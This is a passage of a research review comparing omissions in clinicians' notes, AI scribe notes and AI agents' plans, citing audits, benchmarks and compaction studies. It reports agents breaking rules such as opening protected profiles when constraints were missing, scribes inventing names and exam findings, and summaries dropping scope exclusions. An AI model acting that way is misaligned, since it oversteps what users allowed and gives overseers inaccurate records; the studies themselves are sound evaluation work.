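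The prediction about limits partly depends on the one about slots. If a plan has a heading for things the agent must not touch, the agent has a place to put "Leave Dad's letters alone" and should keep it more often. If the agent still drops such instructions, the format isn't the main reason, and the agent may be treating limits as less important than tasks.

### Where the comparison breaks down

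The explanation based on format probably applies best to agents, since they also fill in set forms, such as the seven-part plan described earlier. Language models also learn from large amounts of text what a plan usually contains, so an agent may supply the usual content even without a template. Judgements of relevance matter too, since an agent has to decide which parts of a request bear on the task. A plan also has readers, though no insurer pays based on what it documents. It may need to satisfy both a user who wants something short and an agent that needs steps to carry out.

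Forgetting explains agents' omissions less well than people's. An agent can have the user's exact words in front of it while it writes the plan, and it doesn't get tired at the end of a clinic. If it still leaves out Dad's letters, poor memory isn't the reason. But when the software replaces a long conversation with a summary, the agent may no longer have the original words.

The interruption explanation applies only partly to AI agents. Nobody cuts off a user who is typing a request, so the user can mention the solicitor, the letters and the dread in one message. But an agent that replies with a few multiple-choice questions could steer the conversation much as a doctor's closed questions do.

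Agents may also do better than clinicians, because developers train language models to follow instructions. "Leave Dad's letters alone" is an instruction, whereas a doctor has to work out what to do about a patient's fear of ending up like their father. Agents might therefore keep explicit limits well but still lose reasons and doubts, in which case the clinical pattern would predict only some of their losses.

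An omission can do more damage when an agent makes it. Weiner and colleagues point out that a clinician or patient may remember a missing item at a later visit. An agent can act on a faulty plan within seconds, often with nobody else checking, and a deleted letter may be gone before anyone notices. But the user can ask to see the plan before the agent acts, whereas a clinician may not write the note until the patient has gone home.

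The comparison with medical notes would be misleading if the kind of content made little difference to what agents lost. For example, agents might mostly drop whatever came in the middle of a long request, whether it was a deadline, a reason or a doubt. Length and position would then explain the losses, and any resemblance would be a coincidence. Researchers could test this by moving the same sentence around within a request. Separately, they could add or remove a heading for it in the plan. If the heading made no difference, the explanation based on format would fail too.

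Researchers would also need to look at what the agent does, because an agent that still has the original request may follow an instruction missing from its plan. If agents reliably left Dad's letters alone whether or not the plan mentioned them, the omission would matter only to a person checking the plan.

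## Do AI systems that write medical notes lose the same things?

AI scribe software listens to a medical visit and drafts the clinical note, which the clinician should correct before signing. It does the same job as the clinicians in the earlier studies, but it works from a transcript, so forgetting can't explain what it leaves out. If scribes still lose the same things as clinicians, one possible reason is that the software learned clinicians' habits from the notes they wrote.

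### From sound to note

*From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (Kuhn, 2026) divides the process into three stages. A microphone captures the sound. Speech recognition turns the sound into a transcript and estimates who said what. A language model then turns the transcript into a note in the format the clinician wants. Each stage works only from the output of the one before, so a later stage can't recover what an earlier one lost.

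A microphone misses anything that isn't said aloud, such as a patient pointing to where it hurts. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* (Menz, Scarfo and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss in 100 simulated interviews about patients' medicines. Pharmacists filmed the interviews with camera glasses, and the researchers gave a scribe built on Google's Gemini model either the video or the sound alone. Of 2,160 details, the scribe omitted 10 with video and 358 with sound alone. It got the strength and form of each medicine right 97% of the time with video and 28% without, because those details were often visible on the packet but not spoken. It correctly recorded the reason for taking the medicine 99% of the time either way. The packets were always in view and the researchers had tuned their instructions for video, so the gap is probably smaller in ordinary visits.

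Almost all the general practitioners in *Ambient scribe in general practice* (2026) said their scribe did not summarise the physical examination correctly, so they typed that part themselves. Doctors don't usually narrate an examination as they do it.

At the transcript stage, the software can get the words right but attribute them to the wrong person, so that a doctor's question becomes a patient's statement or a mother's illness becomes her son's. Kuhn also cites research on home visits in which speech recognition transcribed Black patients less accurately than White patients, so more of what some patients say may be lost before the language model writes anything.

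The last stage is the most like an AI agent writing a plan, since it turns one text into another. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* (Ha, Choon-Kon-Yune and colleagues, 2025) tested six scribes on recordings of four simulated visits. All six omitted something, most often from the history of the current illness, the patient's social history or their lifestyle. One scribe produced excellent transcripts, but its notes consistently left out new social details that bore directly on the illness. Those details were presumably in the transcript, so the scribe lost them while writing the note.

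This stage also translates everyday speech into clinical terms. A clinician quoted in *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations* (2026) had asked a patient "could you hear any voices", and the scribe wrote "denied auditory hallucinations". The clinician was pleased, but the researchers were more cautious because the clinical phrase may suggest a more specific assessment than took place.

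### A census of three scribes

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 consultations through three unnamed commercial AI scribes. British doctors had conducted 57 of the consultations with actors as patients, 45 were simulated American visits, and the researchers wrote the other 40. One scribe produced two notes per consultation, which brought the total to 565 notes.

The researchers used language models both to find errors and to check them. Claude Opus 5 read every note twelve times, eleven times for a particular kind of error and once for anything else. It proposed 13,678 candidate errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to keep. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then separately compared each candidate with the full note and transcript and tried to refute it, and a third model settled disagreements. The 618 candidates that survived came from 177 notes,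 so 31.3% of the notes had at least one verified error.

Two clinicians checked samples of candidate errors without knowing which ones the models had upheld. A physician who co-wrote the paper agreed that 20 of 21 upheld candidates were errors, and a clinician with no other part in the study agreed on 12 of 12. Together they also saw 13 candidates that the models had rejected and judged all 13 to be real errors. The samples are too small to tell whether the models rejected many real errors or clinicians tend to accept whatever someone flags.

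Wrong statements made up 33.5% of the verified errors, additions 29.3%, omissions 23.1% and misplaced text 7.4%, with the rest unclassified. The largest group was errors about allergies and medicines, with 111. One note, for example, halved a dose of paracetamol. Invented names and sexes came next, with 93. One note gave a patient whose name was inaudible the name "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy. These counts include repeats, and by one estimate the 618 errors represent about 265 distinct ones. The scribes had no patient records to draw on, as they would in some clinics. Without the invented identities and dates, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8%.

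Several of the errors resemble those predicted for agents' plans. Two scribes recorded examination findings from telephone consultations, where nobody could have examined the patient, much as clinicians' templates insert examinations that never took place. In 46 cases, a scribe turned something proposed into something done, which is a change of force. For example, it recorded a heart tracing as done when the clinic had not yet booked it, and a choice between two antibiotics as two prescriptions.

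One scribe often left out the diagnosis the doctor had given the patient but kept the advice that followed from it. The notes lost the reason for the advice, just as the plan for the family's folder lost the solicitor. All 53 errors in this group came from that one product, so the way it formats notes is probably the cause.

The scribes also recorded a treatment the doctor had withdrawn, an error that could easily happen when someone instructs an agent. A doctor proposed a thumb splint, then said "sorry yeah not a thumb spica we're gonna brace your arm". The note recorded "Thumb spica applied". Two of the scribes made this mistake, but in a single consultation, so it's unclear how common it is.

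### How the standard changes the count

Fox and colleagues also tested how much their results depended on the reviewing models' instructions. They had Claude Opus 5 review 115 of the notes, with 1,295 candidate errors, again with the same evidence and settings but a more lenient instruction.

The strict instruction was to refute a candidate "if at all defensible" and to reject it when uncertain. The lenient one was to uphold anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, "even if it is minor, arguable, or a matter of documentation practice". The model upheld 9.3% of candidates under the strict instruction and 79.0% under the lenient one. Switching from strict to lenient changed 902 verdicts from rejected to upheld and none from upheld to rejected.

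| Reviewer and instruction | Candidates upheld | Notes with at least one error | Omissions as a share of upheld errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% | 33.9% |
| Both, strict, with a third model to settle disagreements | 10.3% | 27.8% | 23.9% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% | 28.2% |

A report could therefore say that about a quarter of the same notes contain errors or that nearly all of them do, and no independent standard exists to show which is right. Fox and colleagues cite a similar result from a company that makes documentation software. When Vachhani and colleagues (2026) counted reasonable clinical inferences as supported, the share of content flagged as hallucinated fell from 35.2% to 9.1%.

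The standard also helps explain why audits disagree about what share of errors are omissions. Biro and colleagues found that omissions made up 54% of one scribe's errors and 83% of another's. Anderson and colleagues found 76% across five scribes, and Kernberg and colleagues found 86% for ChatGPT-4 working from transcripts. Fox and colleagues found only 23.1%, but their strict reviewers upheld 24.6% of candidate fabrications and 6.1% of candidate omissions. Reviewers can check a fabrication by searching the transcript, but to confirm an omission they must judge whether the note needed the missing fact. They also rejected an omission if the fact appeared anywhere else in the note, which was why they had rejected 10 of the 40 omissions that the researchers re-examined. If the reviewers had upheld omissions as often as fabrications, omissions would have been the largest category.

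But strictness can't explain the whole difference. The lenient instruction increased the number of upheld errors more than eightfold, but omissions still made up only 28.2% of them. Changing the model affected that share more, but it remained well below 54%.

How each study searched for errors probably matters more. Only 31.1% of the candidate errors in the sample were omissions. Even if the lenient reviewer had upheld all of them, omissions could have made up no more than about 39% of the errors it upheld. Kernberg's and Anderson's teams checked notes against lists of what each one should contain, which is a good way to find omissions. Fox and colleagues relied on language models, which are worse at detecting missing content than false content. The scribes also differ, since the two that Biro and colleagues tested were 29 percentage points apart under the same reviewers.

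The share of errors that are omissions is a poor measure of loss, because it falls whenever a scribe invents more. The share of notes with an omission is easier to compare. It was 15.4% in the census and 18% in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), in which physicians checked 356 of their own AI-drafted notes. The figures are close, but the methods were so different that this may be a coincidence.

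Fox and colleagues work at Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI, so the company could benefit from their conclusion that buyers should ask how a vendor measured its error rate. They did not use a Composo product in the study. They published their instructions to the models and all 618 errors with evidence from the transcripts, so other researchers can repeat the method. Nobody outside the team can check the figures for each product, though, because the team withheld the notes and the names of the scribes.

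### AI notes against clinicians' notes

The census included no notes written by people, so it can't show whether AI scribes lose more than clinicians do. Studies that compare the two have conflicting results.

In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* (Memon, Brand and colleagues, 2026), a scribe ran silently in Australian hospital clinics while doctors wrote their notes as usual. A senior clinician on the project team then scored 18 pairs of notes out of five. The AI notes scored higher than the doctors' notes for thoroughness (4.56 against 3.94) and organisation (4.67 against 3.89), but slightly lower for accuracy. The clinician judged the notes using a transcript the scribe had produced, so the AI notes could not lose marks for anything the microphone missed.

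By contrast, Reddy and colleagues (2026), as summarised by Fox and colleagues, found that AI notes scored lower than human ones on every measure. Thirty raters scored notes from eleven AI scribes and eighteen human note-takers on the same five standardised cases, without knowing who or what had written them.

Reddy and colleagues' result is the stronger evidence about how scribes compare with people taking part in a test, because the rating was blind and the study included more scribes. It may apply less to ordinary clinics, where doctors have other patients waiting. A scribe could well be more thorough than a rushed doctor but less thorough than a careful note-taker. Both teams used versions of the same quality scale, which may be unreliable. In a study by Walker and colleagues (2017) that Fox and colleagues cite, two sets of ratings of the same 220 emergency department notes had a correlation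 of only 0.07.

People also add invented content to medical notes. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (2025) compared AI notes with notes that medical experts wrote from recordings of the same 97 visits. According to Fox and colleagues, raters found invented content in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the experts' notes. The researchers all had ties to the company that made the AI scribe, though this result is unfavorable to its product.

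### Moods, families and patients' own concerns

The largest study of psychological content in medical notes suggests that AI scribes record more of it than clinicians do. *Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use* (Castro, McCoy and colleagues, 2026) compared 20,302 notes from annual check-ups in Massachusetts. The researchers had a language model score each note for six groups of psychological and neurological symptoms, and notes written with AI scribes scored highest on all six. Length alone doesn't explain this, because notes written with human scribes were longer. But the researchers had no recordings of the visits, so they couldn't tell how much the notes left out or made up.

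More symptoms in the notes did not lead to more treatment. Doctors recorded a depression diagnosis, prescribed an antidepressant or made a mental health referral in 14% of visits with an AI scribe and 17% of visits without one during the same period. Patients in the two groups had similar scores on a depression questionnaire. Most of the gap came from diagnosis codes, since prescriptions and referrals hardly differed. The doctors who chose to use scribes may have differed from the others in ways the study couldn't measure.

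Patients talk about more than symptoms, and the evidence on how AI scribes handle the rest consists mostly of complaints from clinicians. Engan, Landstad and colleagues (2026), in *AI Scribe in Specialized Rehabilitation*, surveyed 18 physicians and 13 psychologists in Norway who had used a scribe for four weeks. The clinicians rated thoroughness lowest of eight qualities. One wrote that the scribe filtered out talk about "upbringing, conflicts", and another wanted more of the patient's social and psychological context. Most of the group still intended to keep using it.

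The psychologists rated the notes 3.7 out of five for succinctness, while the physicians rated them 4.7. Engan and colleagues suggest that psychologists may care more about narrative detail, which concise summaries lose. But succinct means brief and without repetition, so a low score would normally mean that the note was too long. The psychologists also rated thoroughness slightly higher than the physicians did, though that difference may be due to chance. So the ratings don't show that the scribe left out what psychologists wanted to keep.

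An example in *AI-generated documentation of psychiatric interviews* (2026) is closer to the pattern in clinicians' notes. A patient said they had changed antidepressants because of side effects and had never had psychotherapy or stayed in a psychiatric hospital. The AI report emphasised the drugs and the side effects but omitted or scattered the rest, while the human report included all of it.

*Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined comments that doctors submitted while using an AI scribe at a large American hospital system. The doctors complained that notes left out social history and information from carers, and poorly recorded what patients had decided about surgery. Only 55 of the 470 doctors left written comments, and one of them left 151, so the comments show what can go missing but not how often.

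Patients with several concerns may lose more. The general practitioners tended to find summaries worse when a visit covered several complaints, although some said the scribe occasionally separated the complaints well. A doctor in the trial by Memon and colleagues said the scribe sometimes "emphasised the more minor problems".

None of these audits separates omissions by who raised the topic, so nobody yet knows whether AI scribes repeat the gap that Michael Weiner and colleagues found, in which clinicians' notes covered topics raised by patients less completely than those raised by clinicians. The definition of an omission that Taylor and colleagues used could even hide this gap, because they asked physicians whether the draft lacked anything the physicians would have included themselves. If a doctor would have left out a patient's money worries, their absence from the draft would not count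 as an omission. Some of the recorded omissions did involve patients' concerns, including one patient's account of weight loss, fatigue and a change of medication. The physician rated that omission four out of five for potential harm.

Researchers could begin to fill this gap by using the transcript evidence that Fox and colleagues published for their 143 verified omissions to check whether the patient or the clinician raised each omitted point. To turn those counts into rates, researchers would also need to know how many points each side raised in total.

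## Which parts of a request fail to reach an agent's plan?

Medical researchers can compare a note with a recording and list what the note leaves out, but hardly anyone seems to have compared users' requests with agents' plans in this way. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey of how developers build agents, describes two systems that turn people's wishes into written requirements, and points out that their evaluations do not establish how much those requirements cover. The available evidence is less direct. Some researchers work out what a task needed and check how much of it an agent found, while others remove part of the instructions and observe what goes wrong.

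### Requirements recovered from finished code

*SWE-RPG* (Zhou, Chong and colleagues, 2026) took the first approach with 163 real software tasks (113 bug fixes and 50 new features). Each task began with a request sent to a software project and ended with code that the project's developers had accepted. That code shows how the developers settled questions left open in the request, so the researchers could work backwards from it to requirements that were not explicit in the request.

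Ten experienced engineers at large companies explained in interviews what they need to know before starting a job and which omissions most often lead to the wrong result. Their answers were the basis for six categories of implicit requirement.

| Category | Roughly what it covers | Average number per task |
|---|---|---|
| Functional intent | What the change should do, and where it should apply | 1.21 |
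| Business semantics | What terms and rules mean in the users' line of work | 0.60 |
| Technical context | The surrounding software that the change has to fit | 0.72 |
| Interfaces and protocols | How the change exchanges information with other software | 0.99 |
| Code structure and naming | Where the new code belongs and what to call things | 0.47 |
| Data-structure semantics | What the parts of the stored data mean | 0.54 |

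A language model then read each request, the project and the accepted code, and wrote questions and answers about details the work depended on but the request left vague or unsaid. In a separate step, the same model checked each pair against the evidence, and two of the researchers reviewed every pair. The tasks averaged 4.5 implicit requirements, even though the requests averaged 301 words. The team also produced a reference plan for each task. To test a plan, they had a coding agent follow each step and checked that its code did the same job as the developers' code. The plans averaged two steps and nearly twelve constraints.

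One of the requests concerned OpenRefine, a program for cleaning up messy data. When it imported tab-separated files, it removed spaces from the start and end of values, even with the trimming option turned off. The request did not mention comma-separated files, which the same part of the program imports, but under the reference requirements the handling of those files must not change. In the reference plan, the agent finds the branch of the code for tab-separated files and turns off the automatic trimming there, which takes two lines.

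An agent that turned off trimming for every kind of file would satisfy whoever reported the bug, but might surprise people who import comma-separated files. The requirement to leave other file types unchanged is a scope exclusion, like the instruction to leave Dad's letters alone, but it was unstated. It is debatable whether the request lacked anything, since it mentioned only tab-separated files and an agent that took it literally would not have changed the others.

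### How much the agents found

Zhou and colleagues ran three coding agents (Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode) with six models each, twice per task. The agents solved 31.5% of the tasks on average, and the best combination of agent and model solved 49.7%. A language model acting as judge then read the record of each run and decided which reference requirements and which parts of the reference plan the agent had covered.

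All three agents covered intent and scope most reliably and did worse on details closer to the code. Claude Code's weakest category was code structure, where it covered 54.2% of the points. Codex covered 42.0% of the points about code structure and 41.9% of those about data.

| Agent | Where to edit | How to make the change | Constraints and validation | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 79.7% | 64.5% | 41.6% | 32.8% |
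| Codex | 65.6% | 49.0% | 37.1% | 28.5% |
| OpenCode | 43.8% | 31.1% | 24.8% | 33.0% |

Constraints here include what has to stay the same, and validation means checking that the change works. The pattern fits the prediction that plans omit limits on how to do the work more often than they omit the work itself. The judge assessed each point separately, so the pattern can't come from counting whole plans as complete or incomplete, which distorted some of the medical studies.

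Coverage may not measure how well an agent understood the task. OpenCode covered the least of the reference plan but, as the last column shows, solved slightly more tasks than the other two agents. Perhaps it writes less about what it is doing, which would give the judge less to find.

The judge also assessed the whole run, including the agent's edits and tests, rather than a written plan. An agent could therefore get credit for a constraint it discovered halfway through the work. The figures show what agents took into account at some point, which is probably more than they would have written in a plan at the start.

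Zhou and colleagues also had the judge attribute each failed run to the earliest stage at which it went wrong. Depending on the agent and model, missed requirements accounted for 24.5% to 46.0% of all runs, and poor planning for 5.5% to 17.8%. Attributing failures to the earliest stage favours missed requirements over later errors, because a run that missed a requirement and also contained a coding mistake counts only as a missed requirement. The judge seems fairly reliable, since it agreed with people on 46 of 50 failed runs and on 96% of 50 sampled coverage decisions.

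A bigger problem is that accepted code is only a proxy for what the user wanted. Whoever reported the OpenRefine bug wanted the spaces back and probably had no opinion about how the project names things, but the developers' preferences ended up in the code and then in the reference requirements. The code doesn't record what the user wanted but didn't get, or the reason for the request unless it affected how the software works. SWE-RPG is good evidence that agents miss implicit requirements, but it can't show how often they drop something the user said.

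### When the agent writes a plan first

*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing plans themselves. Its 64 software and research tasks each had five requirements, all of which the agent could discover from the project. The user's first instruction covered at most two. In the main example, a shop's checkout keeps timing out and the owner asks for a feature that retries the payment. The shop's records show that timed-out payments have usually gone through, so a simple retry would charge customers twice.

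When three models had to write a plan before starting work, none solved more tasks on the first attempt than it had without one. Kimi K3 solved three fewer, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash two fewer, and GPT-5.6 Luna the same number. Those differences are small, but the share of requirements met fell by 13.5 points for Kimi K3 and 11.3 for DeepSeek, and rose by 4.3 for GPT-5.6 Luna. Agents often stopped exploring too early, wrote a plan for part of the task and then carried out that part. An agent without a plan may still come across the payment records as it works, but one whose plan doesn't mention them presumably has less reason to look.

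Much of what these plans lacked was also missing from the instruction, and this happens in practice too. The same team examined 100 real sessions between users and coding agents, and in 56 of them the first instruction didn't cover everything the project turned out to need. Of the useful requirements that users added later, agents could have inferred 52% by looking at the project.

Users seldom blame the plan. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) sorted failures that users had reported, partly on Reddit. Agents had broken an explicit instruction in 13.0% of the reports and departed from the expected course, such as an agreed plan, in 11.5%. Only 1.8% concerned an unexpected or needlessly complicated plan. But users report what they saw, which is usually the end of the process. A user who asks an agent to leave Dad's letters alone and then finds them moved will say that the agent ignored an instruction,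 even if the agent left the instruction out of its plan.

### Lost goals and lost limits

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-BENCH*, removed information deliberately to see what would happen. They adapted 48 computer tasks, such as setting up folder permissions, transcribing audio and scheduling meetings. Each task had one complete version and six versions in which a particular kind of information was unclear or missing:

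- The **goal** is what the agent should produce. In one task, the complete request asked for the number of lines in a file. The unclear version asked for "a suitable summary", and the version with no goal only said where the file was.
- The **context** is which files, people or sources the agent should use. *LHAW* (2026), an earlier test of incomplete instructions, gives the example of asking an agent to send a report to "the team" without saying which team.
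- The **constraints** are what the agent must not do or open, and when it needs permission.

The researchers tested five models in four harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools and manages what the model sees. With three attempts at every version, this made 20,160 runs. They scored separately whether the agent completed the task and whether it followed the rules. They judged every run by the goal and rules in the complete version.

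| What the agent received | Completed the task | Kept to the rules | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Unclear goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| No goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Unclear context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Unclear constraints | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Missing constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

On average, an unclear or missing goal cut completion by 57.2 percentage points, and unclear or missing context cut it by 51.3 points. Unclear or missing constraints cut completion by only 2.1 points, but they cut compliance with the rules by 73.0 points.

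A lost constraint is hard to notice because an agent without the constraints finishes its task about as often as one that has them. When the constraints were missing, every agent that completed its task had broken at least one rule, and someone who looked only at the finished work might never have known. A missing goal is easier to notice because an agent without a clear goal tends to stop, ask or produce the wrong thing, and the user can see that the job isn't done.

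The same would be true of the family's folder. If the plan left out the goal, the user would find out on Thursday, when the folder was still a mess. If it left out only the line about Dad's letters, the user would get a tidy folder on time and might not look for the letters for months.

### Can an agent break a rule it never received?

As a test of obedience, it is unfair to mark an agent down for breaking a rule that the researchers withheld. The goal scores have a similar problem. An agent can't be expected to count the lines in a file if nobody has told it to, and one that sensibly stops to ask gets no credit for completing the task.

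The results are more useful for measuring how much harm a missing rule causes. An agent that works only from a plan never receives the rules the plan leaves out, so it is in the same position as the agents in this test. The test can't show how often plans leave rules out, because the researchers removed the rules themselves. It also doesn't fully apply to an agent that can still see the original request.

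The test probably also exaggerates how often agents break a rule when it is missing from their plan. In the scheduling task, the complete request told agents not to open protected profiles, and the tool for opening one carried a warning that it exposed private information and wasn't needed. In the version without constraints, the researchers removed both the ban and the warning. They then told the agent to use "any readiness or validation material that appears useful", which implicitly encouraged it to open a protected profile. If the plan had only left out the ban, agents would have been less tempted to open one and might have done so less often.

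The version with unclear constraints resembles a change of force, much like "Confirm deletions where appropriate" in the folder plan. The request forbade only clearly secret material and left the agent to decide whether it needed the profile. Across all the tasks, agents followed the rules in 46.6% of runs when the constraints were unclear, compared with 98.7% when they were clear. In the scheduling task, the tool descriptions had also changed in this version and made the profile sound useful, so the result there can't be attributed to the vague wording alone.

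### Agents rarely ask about missing rules

Agents could recover some of the missing information by asking for it, but they asked at least one question in only 4.9% of runs with missing constraints, compared with 15.6% of runs with missing context and 31.8% of runs with no goal. That makes sense because an agent can tell when it has no goal, but if its task seems clear, it has little reason to suspect that there are constraints it hasn't been given.

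Nobody answered the agents' questions in this study, so Huang and colleagues estimated how much answers would have helped. Whenever an agent asked a question, they replaced the result of that run with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete version of the task. They left the results of all other runs unchanged.

| What was missing | Runs with a question | Actual success | Estimated success with answers |
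|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 31.8% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context | 15.6% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints | 4.9% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

These estimates are optimistic. They assume that the answer supplies everything missing and that the agent then works as well as if it had known from the start. They also leave out any rule the agent broke before it asked, and they count any question relevant to the task, even one unrelated to the missing information.

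Even on these assumptions, answers would barely help with missing constraints, because agents seldom asked questions. In the few runs where they did, the estimated success rate was about 65%. How often agents asked also depended heavily on the harness, the software around the model. Averaged over the six incomplete versions, agents in the NullClaw harness asked questions in 26.6% of runs, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three harnesses. The people who build the harness therefore partly determine how often an agent asks.

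### Users do some of the translating

Users may change what they want to say to suit an AI before they write a request. Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, asked 16 professionals to describe a project of several months twice, once for a human colleague and once for an AI. They had 20 minutes for each version, and half wrote the AI version first. The versions for an AI averaged 346 words, compared with 175 for those written for a colleague.

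The researchers compare the version for a colleague to a compass and the version for an AI to railway tracks. Participants gave colleagues a goal and trusted them to work out how to reach it. They gave the AI detailed lists of what to produce, and about half also told it which sources to use or when to stop and check in. One participant wanted the AI to get its search criteria approved before looking for research papers. Another worried that an AI told to "use a database" would choose a powerful one that was very hard to maintain, whereas a colleague would know to pick something simpler.

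These users tried to write down their implicit requirements in advance because they expected the AI to follow what the researchers called "the letter of the instruction, but not the spirit". They added many of the things that agents miss in the other studies, especially limits and process instructions. Their documents for the AI still usually explained why the project mattered, as did those for a colleague, and one participant's version for the AI contained everything in the version for a colleague, followed by a page of extra instructions.

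If someone turns a half-formed wish into a firm instruction before sending it, the plan can match the request perfectly and still be more definite than the person was. Comparing the plan with the request wouldn't reveal this. One participant felt that giving an AI a list of instructions had a "sort of like, finality to it", and added checkpoints to compensate.

Nobody gave these documents to an AI, so the study can't show whether the extra words helped. The participants all came from the researchers' institution and had used AI tools extensively. The researchers told them to imagine an AI with the best models of the time, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, and people may explain less to newer models. A first-time user may also write to an agent as they would to a relative, as the user with the family folder did.

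### Purposes, priorities, preferences and doubts

Most of this evidence comes from software, where tests can usually check requirements. There is less evidence about other parts of people's intent, and there seems to be none about some of them.

The best evidence concerns **preferences**. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied travel planning and shopping in *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* A traveller might ask for restaurants rated at least 3.8 but happily accept 3.3 if the meals were cheap enough. The user's own wording makes the preference look like a strict rule, and an agent that copies the request faithfully will preserve that strictness.

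Agents could question a simulated user, or show it possible plans, before writing a revised set of requirements. In the travel tasks, the original requirements allowed less than 1% of the plans the user would have accepted, weighted by how strongly the user felt about them. The best agent's revision allowed 32%. Adding just the one trade-off hidden in each task allowed 54%. In the shopping tasks, no agent's revision allowed more than about 13%. Agents seldom wrote down any trade-off, and even the best did so in only 39% of its final requirements.

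The researchers kept only tasks that contained a hidden trade-off, so the results don't show how common such trade-offs are. The simulated user also had fixed preferences, while real people may change their minds when they see the options. It was reasonably lifelike, though. When 20 people judged the same kind of choice, the majority agreed with the simulated user in 11 of 12 scenarios, and the group split evenly in the other.

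The evidence on **purposes** consists mostly of examples. In one scenario that Sirdeshmukh and Wetter tested, a user asked for fewer distractions while reading. Agents turned off background sounds that the user had chosen to have on, and didn't turn them back on afterwards. The words "while I read" gave the purpose and implied that any change should be temporary, but the agents treated the request as a list of settings to change. *π-Bench* (2026), a test of personal assistants, similarly reports that agents often did what the user explicitly asked but didn't meet implicit preferences until the user spelled them out.

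The format may cause some of these losses. The system in *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (2026) sorts each request into operations to perform, values the user supplied, constraints, and anything it can't do. "Leave Dad's letters alone" would fit under constraints, but "Mum's solicitor has to find things in it" and "I'm not sure" have no obvious place. The system does link each operation to the words in the request that support it, so the original wording is still easy to look up. But nobody seems to have tested whether purposes are lost more often in a format like this than in one with a heading for them.

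There seems to be no study of whether a plan preserves a user's **priorities**, meaning the order of importance among the things they asked for. The closest is the study of trade-offs in travel and shopping, which shows what someone would give up to get something else. But the user in that study never stated those priorities, so it can't show what happens to stated ones.

There also seems to be no study of whether plans keep users' **doubts**. People do put doubts in writing. For example, the project descriptions that Petridis and colleagues collected included open questions such as "Should this be a mobile application?" *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) tested whether language models disclose their own guesses. Of the 471 answers that models attempted to questions lacking necessary information, only 27 mentioned what was missing or stated an assumption. Models that don't disclose their own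 guesses might also restate a user's guess as fact, but they may handle users' guesses better than their own.

Users can also be wrong without saying that they are unsure. Liu and colleagues examined 100 failed runs in the study that included the payment example. In 10 of them, the main failure was that the agent acted on a user's mistaken belief even though project records contradicted it.

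## What disappears when agents summarise a task or hand it on?

Part of a request can be included in the first plan and still disappear later, because agents on long jobs keep restating their own work. They restate it when they run out of room for the conversation, and again when they pass the job to another agent.

### How compaction works

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. This limit is its context window, which developers measure in tokens (words or pieces of words). The window has to hold everything the agent works from, including the user's messages, the agent's own messages, the files it has opened and the results of its commands, so a long job can easily overfill it.

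*Compaction* is the usual remedy. When the window is nearly full, often at 90% to 95%, the software has the model summarise the work so far, and the agent continues with that summary in place of the history (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026, *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*). If the window fills again, the agent summarises the previous summary and everything since. In tests by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, a history of 100,000 tokens typically shrank to a few hundred.

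Compaction doesn't affect files. Suppose the agent tidying the family's shared folder fills its context window halfway through. It can still see how far it got by looking at the subfolders it has made. But the instruction "Leave Dad's letters alone" exists only in the conversation. If the summary omits it, the agent can't recover it from the folder, and later summaries will probably omit it too. Some software saves the full conversation to a file, but an agent that doesn't know it has lost a rule has little reason to search for one.

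### What survived in real coding sessions

Salle and colleagues examined 44 real sessions between users and coding agents, each with at least one compaction. A language model listed 269 instructions that were still in force just before the compaction. An LLM judge (a language model that checks another model's text) then read the summary and decided whether an agent working from it alone would still know about each instruction.

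The summaries lost about 19% of the instructions. They lost only 6.2% of feature requirements, which describe what to build. But they lost 35.9% of process instructions, such as pausing for review between phases, and 36.8% of scope exclusions. The sample was small, with only 39 process instructions. Scoring by a second judge, from a different company, gave an overall loss of 24.5%. Process instructions and scope exclusions again had much higher loss rates than feature requirements, but the two judges' scores differed on which of these two categories had the highest.

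Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary focuses on what it needs to continue the task, and that it can continue without the rules, though not correctly. They also note that an agent can work out what it was building from its files. That makes losing a feature requirement less harmful, but it can't explain why summaries keep feature requirements, because the judge saw only the summary. The judge's standard may partly explain why. The judge counted an instruction as preserved if the summary clearly implied it, and a report that the agent has built a feature implies that someone wanted it. A report of finished work rarely implies that a particular file was off limits.

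### Losses over repeated summaries

The same team tested repeated compaction with ProgramBench, in which an agent has to write its own version of an existing program that it can run but whose code it can't read. The opening message contains three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. For each summary, the agents were told to include constraints that should persist. On average, the first summary still omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65.

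| Model | Rules missing from the average summary (of 3) | Summaries missing all three |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 25% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 80% |

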